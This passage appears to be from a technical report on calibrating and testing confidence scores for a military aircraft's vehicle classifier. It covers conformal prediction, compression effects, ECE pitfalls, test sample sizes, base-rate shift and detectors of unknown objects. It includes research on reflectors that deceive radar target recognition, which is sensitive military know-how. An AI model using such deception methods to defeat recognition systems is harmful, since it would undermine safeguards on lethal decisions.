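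The list contains the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90 percent. Statisticians call this probability "coverage". The same word can also mean the share of cases that the system classifies on its own, so a contract should distinguish the two. The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, but a poor classifier will produce long lists.

The guarantee assumes that the new image and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's result is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900. A distribution shift breaks this assumption, and the choice of images can too, because thirty consecutive frames of one truck are nearly the same observation repeated. Taking one image per vehicle from many separate patrols is safer. If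 an object belongs to none of the system's known classes, the list cannot contain the correct one.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. If a fifth of the vehicles are civilian, the lists could include the correct class for 97 percent of military vehicles but only 62 percent of civilian ones and still reach 90 percent overall. Developers can set a separate threshold for each class to prevent this. The guarantee also doesn't limit selective risk. If half the images get a list with a single class, all the misses could be among them, and one label in five would be wrong, while the contract allows one in twenty.

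Some methods are called "conformal" in a looser sense. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for microcontrollers that looks for sudden changes between recent inputs and abstains on the most suspicious. It sets its threshold from recent uncertainty scores, without data on which answers were correct, so it controls how often the system abstains but does not limit how often it is wrong. If fog makes every image bad, the threshold can rise with the scores until the system accepts most images again. The monitor was typically 50 to 60 percent smaller and 30 to 45 percent faster than ensembles and a related method, some of which did not fit into the smaller chip's memory.

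### Delay and power on real processors

*Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents dropout networks designed for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The table lists their results alongside those for a microcontroller and a small ARM processor. The tasks differ, so only figures from the same source are comparable.

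| Source and hardware | Method | Delay | Energy or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, microcontroller | Monte Carlo dropout | 5.36 s | 52.53 mJ per score |
| Klein and colleagues, ARM Cortex-A76 | One plain pass | 13 ms | – |
| Same processor | 30 sampled passes | 14.7 s | – |
| Same processor | One pass with means and variances | 158 ms | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, FPGA | Three dropout passes | 3.64 ms | 4.65 W |
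| Desktop graphics processor | Three dropout passes | 16.73 ms | 112 W |

By the ARM figures, one pass with means and variances is 93 times as fast as 30 sampled passes. Much of that gap comes from software, because Klein and colleagues ran the sampled network in a general-purpose programming tool but tuned the compiled code for the others. Thirty plain passes at 13 milliseconds each would take 390 milliseconds, plus some time to sample the connection strengths. With equally good software, the advantage might be closer to threefold.

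The FPGA's power result is impressive, but the network has only ten main layers, and the delay figure is an estimate from the design software. Zhang and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. On civilian satellite radar images of Houston, their most accurate design had an accuracy of 87.10 percent and a calibration error of 7.43 percent. Another had an accuracy of 86.54 percent and a calibration error of 1.32 percent. A supplier who chose by accuracy alone would gain about half a percentage point but get much less reliable confidence scores.

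The microcontroller's built-in neural accelerator cut the energy for dropout from 52.53 millijoules to 3.85. Filtering recordings by distance before classifying them took 1.93 to 6.99 millijoules without the accelerator. These savings matter for a heart monitor with a tiny battery but less for the aircraft, where delay is the tighter limit. If the aircraft's computer draws 30 watts, twenty passes use 12 joules per detection, or 2 watt-hours for 600 detections in an hour.

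### What compression does to the scores

Before installing a network, developers often compress it by replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. This step, called quantization, cuts memory use to a quarter, according to *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026). Engineers use sample images, which they call a "calibration dataset", to choose the range that the 256 values span. This is unrelated to the calibration of confidence scores, so a supplier who says that a compressed network "was calibrated" may mean only that engineers chose this range.

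Rounding shifts the raw numbers slightly. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that the top answer cannot change if every shift is smaller than half the gap between the two largest raw numbers. The vehicle under the trees has raw numbers of 2.0 for armored vehicle and 1.2 for truck, so half the gap is 0.4. If compression lowers the first by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3, the answer is still "armored vehicle", but its score falls from 0.63 to 0.49. With an abstention threshold of 0.6, the system would now refer an image it previously labeled, and a test of accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

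The damage from compression varies between networks. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), 8-bit compression reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 from 73.0 to 66.5 percent. Wide ResNet-50 lost only 1 or 2 percent in accuracy but 8 percent in AUC, a measure of how well its scores separate the classes.

Compression can improve calibration or make it worse. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that, among models that link images and text, calibration improved in some trained on curated data and deteriorated in others trained on noisy web data. Compressing the text part did far more harm than compressing the image part. Compression without further training generally left the raw outputs on the wrong scale. Setting a new temperature can partly correct the scale, but it cannot undo rounding errors that differ from image to image.

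The supplier should therefore fit the temperature and any conformal threshold after compression, and testers should record scores from the flight computer. Ibrahim and colleagues measured energy use on the microcontroller but detection quality on a PC, and assumed both would give the same outputs. That assumption is reasonable for comparing methods but not for accepting a weapon system, where a different chip or software library may round differently.

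### Bayesian networks for radar target recognition

A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each connection strength instead of a single value. For each image, it draws several sets of strengths, runs a pass with each, and averages the scores. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) used such networks to detect attempts to deceive radar target recognition. The data came from MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten classes of army vehicles, with 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing.

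The attack adds a few small reflectors to a vehicle. In simulated attacks with three reflectors per vehicle, the accuracy of three classifiers fell from 97 or 98 percent to between 8 and 17 percent. Ye and colleagues expected altered images to cause more disagreement between passes, since the training data contained nothing like them. They set an alarm threshold using 50 normal and 50 altered images. The networks detected 66 to 86 percent of altered images when false alarms were accepted on 10 percent of normal ones, and 81 to 92 percent when they were accepted on 20 percent.

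Half the test images were altered, far more than a patrol would normally encounter. Suppose 6 of the aircraft's 600 hourly detections were altered and an infrared version of the method worked equally well. At the 20 percent setting, the operator would get about 119 false alarms and 5 real ones an hour, and checking them would take more than two-thirds of that hour. Ye and colleagues also set the threshold using the same kind of attack they tested. An enemy who knew about the alarm could look for reflector positions that cause little disagreement.

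The paper reports neither delay nor calibration, so it supports using disagreement as a warning but not as a confidence score. A year later, Zhou and colleagues reviewed radar target recognition and still listed uncertainty estimation as future work.

### Matching the method to the constraint

If the computer has time for only one pass, temperature scaling is the sensible starting point. It adds almost no delay and leaves every answer unchanged, but it is not enough on its own for handling unknown objects. A distance filter can help with those, but it requires running a second, smaller network. It did better than dropout or ensembles on two of the four hidden disease groups. A last-layer method needs only a small extra calculation, though the CINIC-10 result is a reason for caution. Evidential outputs are harder to justify because they added nothing useful to the ordinary scores in the drone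 tests.

An ensemble is the better choice, based on the street-scene comparison, if the computer has time for several passes and memory for several networks. Dropout suits a computer that has time for several passes but too little memory for five networks. Developers can add conformal prediction to any of these methods if the buyer wants a stated error rate and can supply images that resemble those of the mission.

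The aircraft can combine methods. It could run a single pass with temperature scaling and a distance check on every detection, then run a five-member ensemble on any vehicle that the operator is considering for a strike, since 100 milliseconds is short compared with the operator's 20 seconds. The two stages may score the same vehicle differently, so the contract must state which score the operator sees and which one triggers abstention. None of the hardware comparisons used infrared images of military vehicles, so the supplier should repeat them with such images on the flight computer before the design is frozen.

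## Checking that stated confidence matches accuracy

The aircraft's contract lets confidence and accuracy differ by up to 5 percentage points, but that margin is a placeholder. To replace it, the buyer needs to know how testers measure the difference, which errors the measurement can miss, and how many images the measurement requires.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Testers group many answers into bins by confidence score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are correct. They need many answers because a single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.7 was correct. A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a well-calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one lie below it.

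The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) × |*A*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in band *i*, *n* is the total, *A*ᵢ is the share of correct answers in the band and *C*ᵢ is its average score. Suppose the aircraft's classifier produces these results on 10,000 test images:

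| Score band | Answers | Average score | Correct | Gap in points | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 500 | 0.55 | 53% | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 700 | 0.65 | 61% | 4 | 0.28 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 71% | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 1,800 | 0.86 | 82% | 4 | 0.72 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 6,000 | 0.98 | 95% | 3 | 1.80 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 3.3 points. Every band is within the 5-point margin, so the classifier passes.

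The ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. This split would be useful here because overconfidence can lead to an unintended engagement, while underconfidence mostly sends the operator images that the classifier could have handled.

### Errors that the bands hide

The top band matters most because an operator is most likely to approve a strike on a vehicle with a high score. Suppose 600 of the band's 6,000 answers have scores from 0.90 to 0.96, averaging 0.93, but only 75 percent of them are correct. The other 5,400 average almost 0.99 and are 97 percent correct, so the gap for the whole band is still 3 points and the classifier passes.

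*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes a real network whose confidence scores between 0.9 and 1 differed from its accuracy by only 2.15 points on average. Yet fewer than 73 percent of the answers it scored from 0.90 to 0.96 were correct.

Testers can instead use bands with equal numbers of answers, which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes as more reliable than bands of equal width. With ten bands of 1,000 answers each, the 600 bad answers would share a band with the 400 answers that have the next-highest scores, and the gap in that band would be about 11 points.

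Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a band. If 500 answers have a stated confidence of 0.72 and are 80 percent correct, and another 500 have a stated confidence of 0.78 and are 70 percent correct, a single band from 0.7 to 0.8 has a gap of zero. Splitting the band at 0.75 shows a gap of 8 points in each half.

Very narrow bands make calibration error look larger than it is, because each band holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 25 answers a score of 0.8, chance alone makes the share of correct ones miss 80 percent by about 6 points on average. With 2,500 answers, the average miss is about 0.6 points. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) treats these effects as separate biases, one from grouping the scores and one from having a limited number of test images. A supplier allowed to choose the bands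 after seeing the results can pick the ones that make its system look best.

A program can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be useless. If half the test vehicles are armored, a program that answers "armored vehicle, 0.5" every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish armored vehicles from others.

### The Brier score and log loss

Testers compute the Brier score without bands. For each image, they add up (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² over the classes, where *p*ₖ is the score for class *k* and *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They then average these sums over all images, and a lower average is better. For the vehicle under the trees, with scores of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09, the sum is 0.22 if it is an armored vehicle and 0.92 if it is a truck.

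Log loss averages the training penalty, the negative logarithm of the correct class's score, over the test images. The same vehicle contributes 0.46 if it is armored and 1.27 if it is a truck.

A classifier gets its best expected result on either measure by giving the true probabilities. But Kirchenbauer, Oaks and Heim (2022) point out in *What Is Your Metric Telling You?* that neither measures calibration directly. Both also improve when a classifier becomes more accurate. With two classes, a classifier that always states 0.7 confidence and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.42. Another that always states 0.85 and is right 95 percent of the time is underconfident by 10 percentage points, but has a better Brier score of 0.115.

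A single image can also raise log loss sharply. If the model gives an image's correct class a score of 0.0001, that image adds 9.2 to the total, as much as 20 images like the vehicle under the trees.

The measures can disagree on real data too. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) corrected the scores of nine classifiers of eye photographs with isotonic regression, which maps old scores to new ones along a curve that never falls. On photographs from a second dataset, the ECE improved for all nine, but the Brier score of one worsened from 0.180 to 0.190.

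### Naming the metric, the bands and the classes

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* counts 82 major metrics and estimates that researchers have added about ten a year since 2017. The four families of classifier metrics work from individual answers, bands of stated confidence, fitted curves or running totals, and a separate family covers object detectors. "A calibration error below 5 percent" could refer to dozens of these metrics, so a contract has to name the metric and define the bands.

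A calibration requirement also has to state which scores it covers. The review distinguishes top-label calibration, which covers only the score of the chosen class, from class-wise calibration, which covers each class separately, and full calibration, which covers all the scores for an image jointly. Top-label calibration is the most common, but it lets errors in different classes offset each other. Suppose a system labels 500 vehicles "armored vehicle" and 500 "civilian vehicle", each with a score of 0.9. If 84 percent of the armored labels and 96 percent of the civilian labels are correct, overall accuracy is exactly 90 percent. The scores then appear perfectly calibrated, but the armored labels, which could lead to a strike, are wrong 16 percent of the time instead of 10.

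Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend measuring calibration for the predictions the user will act on, such as those for one class or those with scores above 0.95. Testers can also add up the scores of classes that call for the same action. If the rules permit strikes on both armored vehicles and military trucks, confusing the two matters less than misidentifying a civilian vehicle. The vehicle under the trees then has a combined score of 0.91 for "military", and testers check how often vehicles with that score really are military. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the usual ECE ranked classifiers differently from these narrower measures, and many correction methods that lowered the usual ECE did not consistently lower the others.

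The aircraft's software also has to find each vehicle and draw a box around it. Testers usually count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is a large enough fraction of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose that of 100 boxes scored 0.9, 90 reach an overlap of one half but only 70 reach three quarters. The scores are calibrated under the looser rule but 20 points too high under the stricter one. Expected calibration error (ECE) also leaves out missed vehicles, because they get no score. A detector that finds only 60 of 100 armored vehicles can have an ECE of zero, so the contract needs a separate limit on misses.

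Testers also need to know what each vehicle really was. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume a single true label for each image, even when the people labeling it disagree. If 60 percent of analysts call a certain kind of blur an armored vehicle and testers adopt the majority view, every such image counts as armored, and a sensible score of 0.6 looks 40 points too low. Testers can avoid this problem by using ground records of which vehicle stood where.

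### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the buyer wants evidence that at most a share *p* of the high-scoring answers are wrong. If the true share were exactly *p*, each independent answer would be correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* answers in a row would all be correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

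For an error limit of 5 percent, the formula gives 58.4, so testers need 59 cases without an error. A limit of 1 percent requires 299 such cases, and a limit of 0.1 percent requires 2,995, the same number as for the weapon lock. For small limits, the number is about 3/*p*.

Good classifiers often fail such short tests. A classifier that is wrong 1 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of getting 59 answers in a row right. If the buyer allows one error, the test grows to 93 cases for the 5 percent limit and 473 for the 1 percent limit.

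Only answers with high scores count toward these totals. If the system labels one detection in five "armored vehicle" with a high enough score, testers need about 15,000 vehicles to collect 2,995 such answers.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which video frames are not. A camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds records 59 frames of one truck in about two seconds. If the classifier mistakes the truck for an armored vehicle in the first frame, it will probably do so in most of the others. When each vehicle appears in *m* frames, statisticians estimate the number of independent cases by dividing the total number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors in frames of the same vehicle. With 300 frames per vehicle and a correlation of 0.5, each vehicle counts as about two independent cases. If the classifier gets either all or none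 of each vehicle's frames right, 3,000 correctly classified frames of ten vehicles count as only ten cases. Ten correct cases show with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below 26 percent.

Images from the same patrol share weather and terrain, so the system's errors on them may be related. The review describes bootstrapping, in which testers repeatedly draw new samples from the test data and recalculate the metric to see how much it varies. They should draw whole patrols rather than single images, or the result will look more certain than it is.

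Random samples also provide little evidence about performance in rare conditions. Among 299 correct answers, perhaps three involve a vehicle under a camouflage net at dawn. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI testing therefore calls for separate tests of average and worst-case performance. A planned sample can measure the average, but finding the worst cases requires a search in which testers use each result to choose the next test.

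### What no calibration test can guarantee

A softmax score can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so 10,000 images produce nearly 10,000 different scores. One correct answer with a score of 0.9137 does not show how often answers with exactly that score are correct. Testers can group nearby scores into bands and treat them as equal, but this can hide large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

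*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works like this. A classifier is right three times in four and always gives a score of 0.75, so its ECE is zero. If the score changes to 0.749 whenever the answer is right and 0.751 whenever it is wrong, the ECE jumps to 37.6 points, because every answer scored 0.749 is right and every answer scored 0.751 is wrong. Across a band from 0.7 to 0.8, the gap between average score and accuracy is still almost zero.

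*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that more data cannot solve this problem in general. If the scores are continuous, any upper limit on the expected calibration error (ECE) that holds with 95 percent probability for every data distribution will almost always be at least as large as the average distance between score and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a perfectly calibrated classifier whose scores all lie very close to 0.9, that distance is about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Even with a million images, a method that calculates such a limit could not normally certify an ECE below 0.18, although the true value is zero.

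Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that correcting confidence scores by temperature scaling cannot provide a calibration guarantee that holds for all data, but sorting the scores into bands and giving each band one value can.

For fixed bands, testers can get an upper limit on the banded ECE by adding an allowance of √(2 ln(1/δ)/*n*) to the measured value, where *n* is the number of independent test images and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With 10,000 images and a risk of 5 percent, the allowance is 2.4 points, so the classifier in the table has a banded ECE of at most 5.7 points with 95 percent confidence. If a classifier reports only a few fixed scores and each has its own band, the banded ECE and the full ECE are the same, so the limit applies to both. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) notes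 that using bands makes the calibration error measurable but loses some detail, which increases the average squared error of the scores.

Rossellini and colleagues propose another measure, cutoff calibration error. It is the largest average error over any range of scores, after weighting each range by the share of answers in it. It suits decisions based on a threshold, and testers can estimate it for continuous scores. But with 10,000 images the proven margin of error is 22 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 200,000. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, since the formula has to cover the worst case.

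These proofs concern guarantees that hold however accuracy varies with the score. If accuracy changes smoothly as the score rises, which is plausible for most classifiers, ordinary bands give a good estimate.

### From Guo and colleagues to current vision models

Meteorologists checked the calibration of rain forecasts long before neural networks were common. The current interest dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues reported that image networks such as ResNet and DenseNet were overconfident and proposed temperature scaling as a remedy. They measured calibration using only the top score for each image, grouped into 15 bands of equal width, and many later studies did the same.

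Some newer networks are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six types of network on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the newer ones, was right on 86.2 percent of images but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points because its confidence scores were too low. The older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8 percent and had an ECE of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1, leaving ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated.

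On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of the models' age. The aircraft's task resembles the medical ones more than ImageNet, because it has few classes and probably few training images.

Overconfidence persists in some models. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) tested seven models that reconstruct scenes from images. All were overconfident wherever reference data allowed a comparison, most of all where their confidence was highest, and longer training did not help. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies of models that process both images and text. One found that they state almost 100 percent confidence in objects that are not in the picture, and the other found that GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision were persistently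 overconfident. A buyer cannot tell from a network's age or type whether its confidence scores will be too high or too low.

### Aerial images and the Pentagon's test tools

The closest published test to the aircraft's task comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification for DL*, Skurikhin, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) tested ten classifiers on RESISC45, a set of satellite and aerial images in 45 categories such as harbors, bridges and power stations. The test set had 6,300 images, 140 per category. They also made ten copies of the test set with changes to properties such as rotation, contrast and brightness.

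Networks that had first trained on ImageNet were more accurate and better calibrated than those trained only on aerial images, and the two transformers did best. ResNet50 came close to the transformers on the original images but fell behind on the altered copies, where ConvNeXt overtook it. Using 30 bands instead of 10 made no significant difference to the ECE, so the choice of bands does not always affect calibration. However, the test set had equal numbers of every category, which a patrol over farmland would rarely encounter, and the researchers name unbalanced data as the next thing to study.

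The Pentagon has shown interest in this kind of test for several years. In *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, Elliott (2022), then head of testing at the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), listed "confidence calibration testing" as a resource in a tool collection called the T&E Factory. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* refers programs to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops shared test software.

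JATIC's tools are most useful for preparing the test images. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes a toolkit that alters images to imitate a particular sensor's effects, much as the Los Alamos researchers did. DataEval can detect drift and unfamiliar inputs. But OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, which lists tools for bias, data shift, robustness and explaining a model's output, names none for calibration. A program will probably have to write its own calibration test. The calculation takes a few lines of code, so most of the expense is in obtaining labeled images.

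### A calibration requirement for the aircraft

The buyer can now replace the first requirement's 5-point margin with something stricter where it matters:

> The classifier shall give every label one of six scores: 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 or 0.99. Testers shall run it on the flight computer with 10,000 images that the supplier has never seen, taken from at least 100 patrols, with one image per vehicle per patrol. Half the vehicles shall be armored, and ground records shall establish what each vehicle is. An answer is correct if its label is right and the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Testers shall group the answers by label and score. In every group of at least 500 answers, the percentage correct shall be no more than 5 percentage points below the score and no more than 10 above it. Testers shall pool the smaller groups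 and compare the percentage correct with the average score, using the same limits. The system shall answer "armored vehicle, 0.99" for at least 40 percent of the armored vehicles, with any it misses counted in the total. In a random sample of 2,000 such answers, no more than 29 shall be wrong.

The six fixed scores prevent the average over a wider band from masking errors in part of it. Grouping by label prevents accurate civilian labels from offsetting inaccurate armored ones. The limits are tighter for overconfidence because it is the more dangerous error. Even so, a group scored 0.85 whose true accuracy is only 77 percent would pass about 6 percent of tests. A buyer who finds that too lenient needs larger groups.

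A 5-point margin would be far too loose for the top score, since it would allow six wrong answers in a hundred instead of one. If a classifier makes no more than 29 errors in 2,000 answers at that score, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate there is below 2 percent. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 percent, as the score implies, would pass this test about 98 percent of the time. The shortest test that gives the same assurance requires 149 answers without an error, and the same classifier would pass it only 22 percent of the time.

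The 40 percent minimum stops a supplier from passing by rarely using the top score. With 5,000 armored vehicles in the test, it also ensures at least 2,000 answers to sample.

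## Checking confidence under changed conditions and on unknown objects

The calibration requirement for the aircraft covers images from the specified operating conditions, and half of those images show armored vehicles. A classifier can meet this requirement and still report misleading scores on patrol. Armored vehicles may be rarer there, the weather or camera may differ, some objects may belong to no class the classifier has learned, and an enemy may be trying to deceive it.

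### When armored vehicles are rare

Suppose the classifier labels a vehicle "armored vehicle, 0.95" on a road where only one vehicle in twenty is armored. If each kind of vehicle looks the same as it did in the test, the correct score can be calculated from the odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false.

1. A score of 0.95 means odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1.
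2. Half the test vehicles were armored, so the odds before seeing the image were 1 to 1. The image multiplied them by 19.
3. On the road, the odds before seeing the image are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19.
4. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.50.

Half of these answers are now wrong, although the classifier has not changed. Even a score of 0.99, the highest the contract allows, now corresponds to only an 84 percent chance of being correct. The operator would need a test-set score of about 0.997 to be 95 percent sure on this road.

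With three classes, the system multiplies each class's score by its new base rate divided by its old one, then divides each result by the sum of all three. The vehicle under the trees has scores of 0.63 for armored vehicle, 0.28 for truck and 0.09 for civilian vehicle. If those classes made up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the test set but make up 5, 5 and 90 percent of the vehicles on the road, the corrected scores are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.79, and the best answer changes to "civilian vehicle".

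The correction requires the base rates on the road, which nobody knows exactly. DataEval's *Glossary* describes black-box shift estimation, which estimates them from the classifier's labels. Suppose the classifier labeled 90 percent of armored vehicles and 10 percent of other vehicles "armored" in testing. If it now gives that label to 14 percent of the traffic, the armored share *p* satisfies 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.14, so *p* is 5 percent.

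With 600 independent detections, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 percent and the corrected score from 0.22 to 0.64. The method also assumes that the classifier's error rates have not changed. If haze raises the share of other vehicles labeled "armored" from 10 to 14 percent, the method estimates that 5 percent of vehicles are armored on a road that has no armored vehicles.

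An outdated correction is harmful too. If an armored column arrives while the software is still set to assume that one vehicle in twenty is armored, a score that should be 0.95 appears as 0.50. The operator should be able to see and change the base rates the system uses.

### Changed sensors and weather

A base rate correction does not help when the images themselves change. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of calibration under such changes in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and tested several methods of estimating uncertainty. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose significantly on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles degraded least, and five networks were enough for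 most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.

Temperature scaling fails when conditions change because developers fit a single number, the temperature, to clean images and then keep it fixed. Suppose the average confidence score and the accuracy on those images are both 90 percent after scaling. If fog then cuts accuracy to 60 percent but the average score only to 85 percent, the classifier is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

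In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found a partial exception in the newer networks they tested, which were underconfident. Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it offset some of that underconfidence. On a newer set of ImageNet-like photographs, these networks' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

Temperature scaling removes this safety margin. With EVA, one of the newer networks, it raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth of five distortion strengths and by 3.4 points at the fifth. A supplier who corrects the scores on clean images may therefore improve its acceptance test results while making the scores less reliable in fog.

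The results for aerial and satellite images are more worrying. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on four sets of such images and simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels. The networks averaged 84 percent accuracy on clean images.

| Simulated change | Accuracy at level 3 | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
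| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

At level 5 the cloud covers the whole image, so low accuracy is unavoidable. A good classifier would also report low confidence, but these mostly did not. At cloud level 3, the expected calibration error (ECE) of networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images rose from 3.4 points to 40.0. For networks pretrained on everyday photographs, it rose less, from 3.8 to 24.1. Temperature scaling made both figures slightly worse, and ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces a range of possible answers, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

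Calibration on clean images also barely predicted which network would be best calibrated under cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. A buyer who compares suppliers only in good weather may therefore choose the wrong one. However, Lehmann and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of fixed networks, and full training might give better results.

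Unfamiliar scenery can reduce accuracy as much as weather does. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles in MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten army vehicles. A network trained on what remained still named the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, because it could recognize each vehicle from the ground around it. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, another network was right on 96.8 percent of images from the places it had trained on and 22.8 percent of images from new places. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised accuracy in new places to 30.8 percent.

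Shaya did not measure confidence, but a network that is right 23 percent of the time is calibrated only if its confidence scores average about 0.23. Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved away from those used in training, averaging 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. If the aircraft keeps the same height on its closer pass, it looks down more steeply, so the second image could be sharper but further from the training angles.

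### How detectors of unknown objects work

When no class fits the object, a calibrated score has no correct value, so the system needs another way to decide whether to reject it. Most detectors of unknown objects calculate one number per image and reject the image if that number is beyond a threshold. They differ in how they calculate the number.

The simplest methods for detecting unknown objects use the classifier's scores and reject an object if its highest score is low. A variant called the energy score takes the network's raw outputs, before softmax, and computes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Raw outputs of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1 give 2.5, while 8.0, 7.2 and 6.1 give 8.5. Softmax turns both sets into 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09, which loses the difference in how strongly the network responded.

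Other detectors measure distance in feature space. A network's next-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and similar images should get similar features. One method measures how far a new image lies from its nearest training images. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far it lies from the average of each class and allows for the spread of that class:

*D*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

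Here *f* is the list of features, *μ* is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread. A feature value 5 away from the average is suspicious if that feature normally varies by 1 within a class, but ordinary if it normally varies by 5.

Residual methods detect features that known objects do not produce. For example, an image with three features is a point in three-dimensional space, and the images of known vehicles might all lie close to a flat sheet in that space. The residual is a new image's distance from the sheet. An image of an unknown object, such as a combine harvester, is easy to reject if it lies far from the sheet, but if it lies on the sheet, its residual is zero and the method cannot reject it.

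These distances are only as useful as the features used to compute them. DataEval warns that a network trained on everyday photographs may produce arbitrary features for aerial infrared images and may not separate similar military vehicles. Before relying on any distance, the supplier should check that images of the same vehicle type lie close together in feature space.

### Results on radar images

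In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicles and treated the other five as unknown, then swapped the two groups. The table gives the AUROC for telling unknown vehicles from known ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Original groups | Groups swapped |
|---|---|---|
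| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance on differences | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ViM, a residual method | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The second row shows Lee and Kim's proposed method, which subtracts the features of training images from those of the new image and examines the differences. Its performance fell less than that of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, but every method got much worse. At its preset threshold, the ordinary distance rejected 80 percent of unknown vehicles before the swap and 9 percent after it. A supplier who chooses the unknown objects for a test can therefore make the same detector appear to work very well or very badly.

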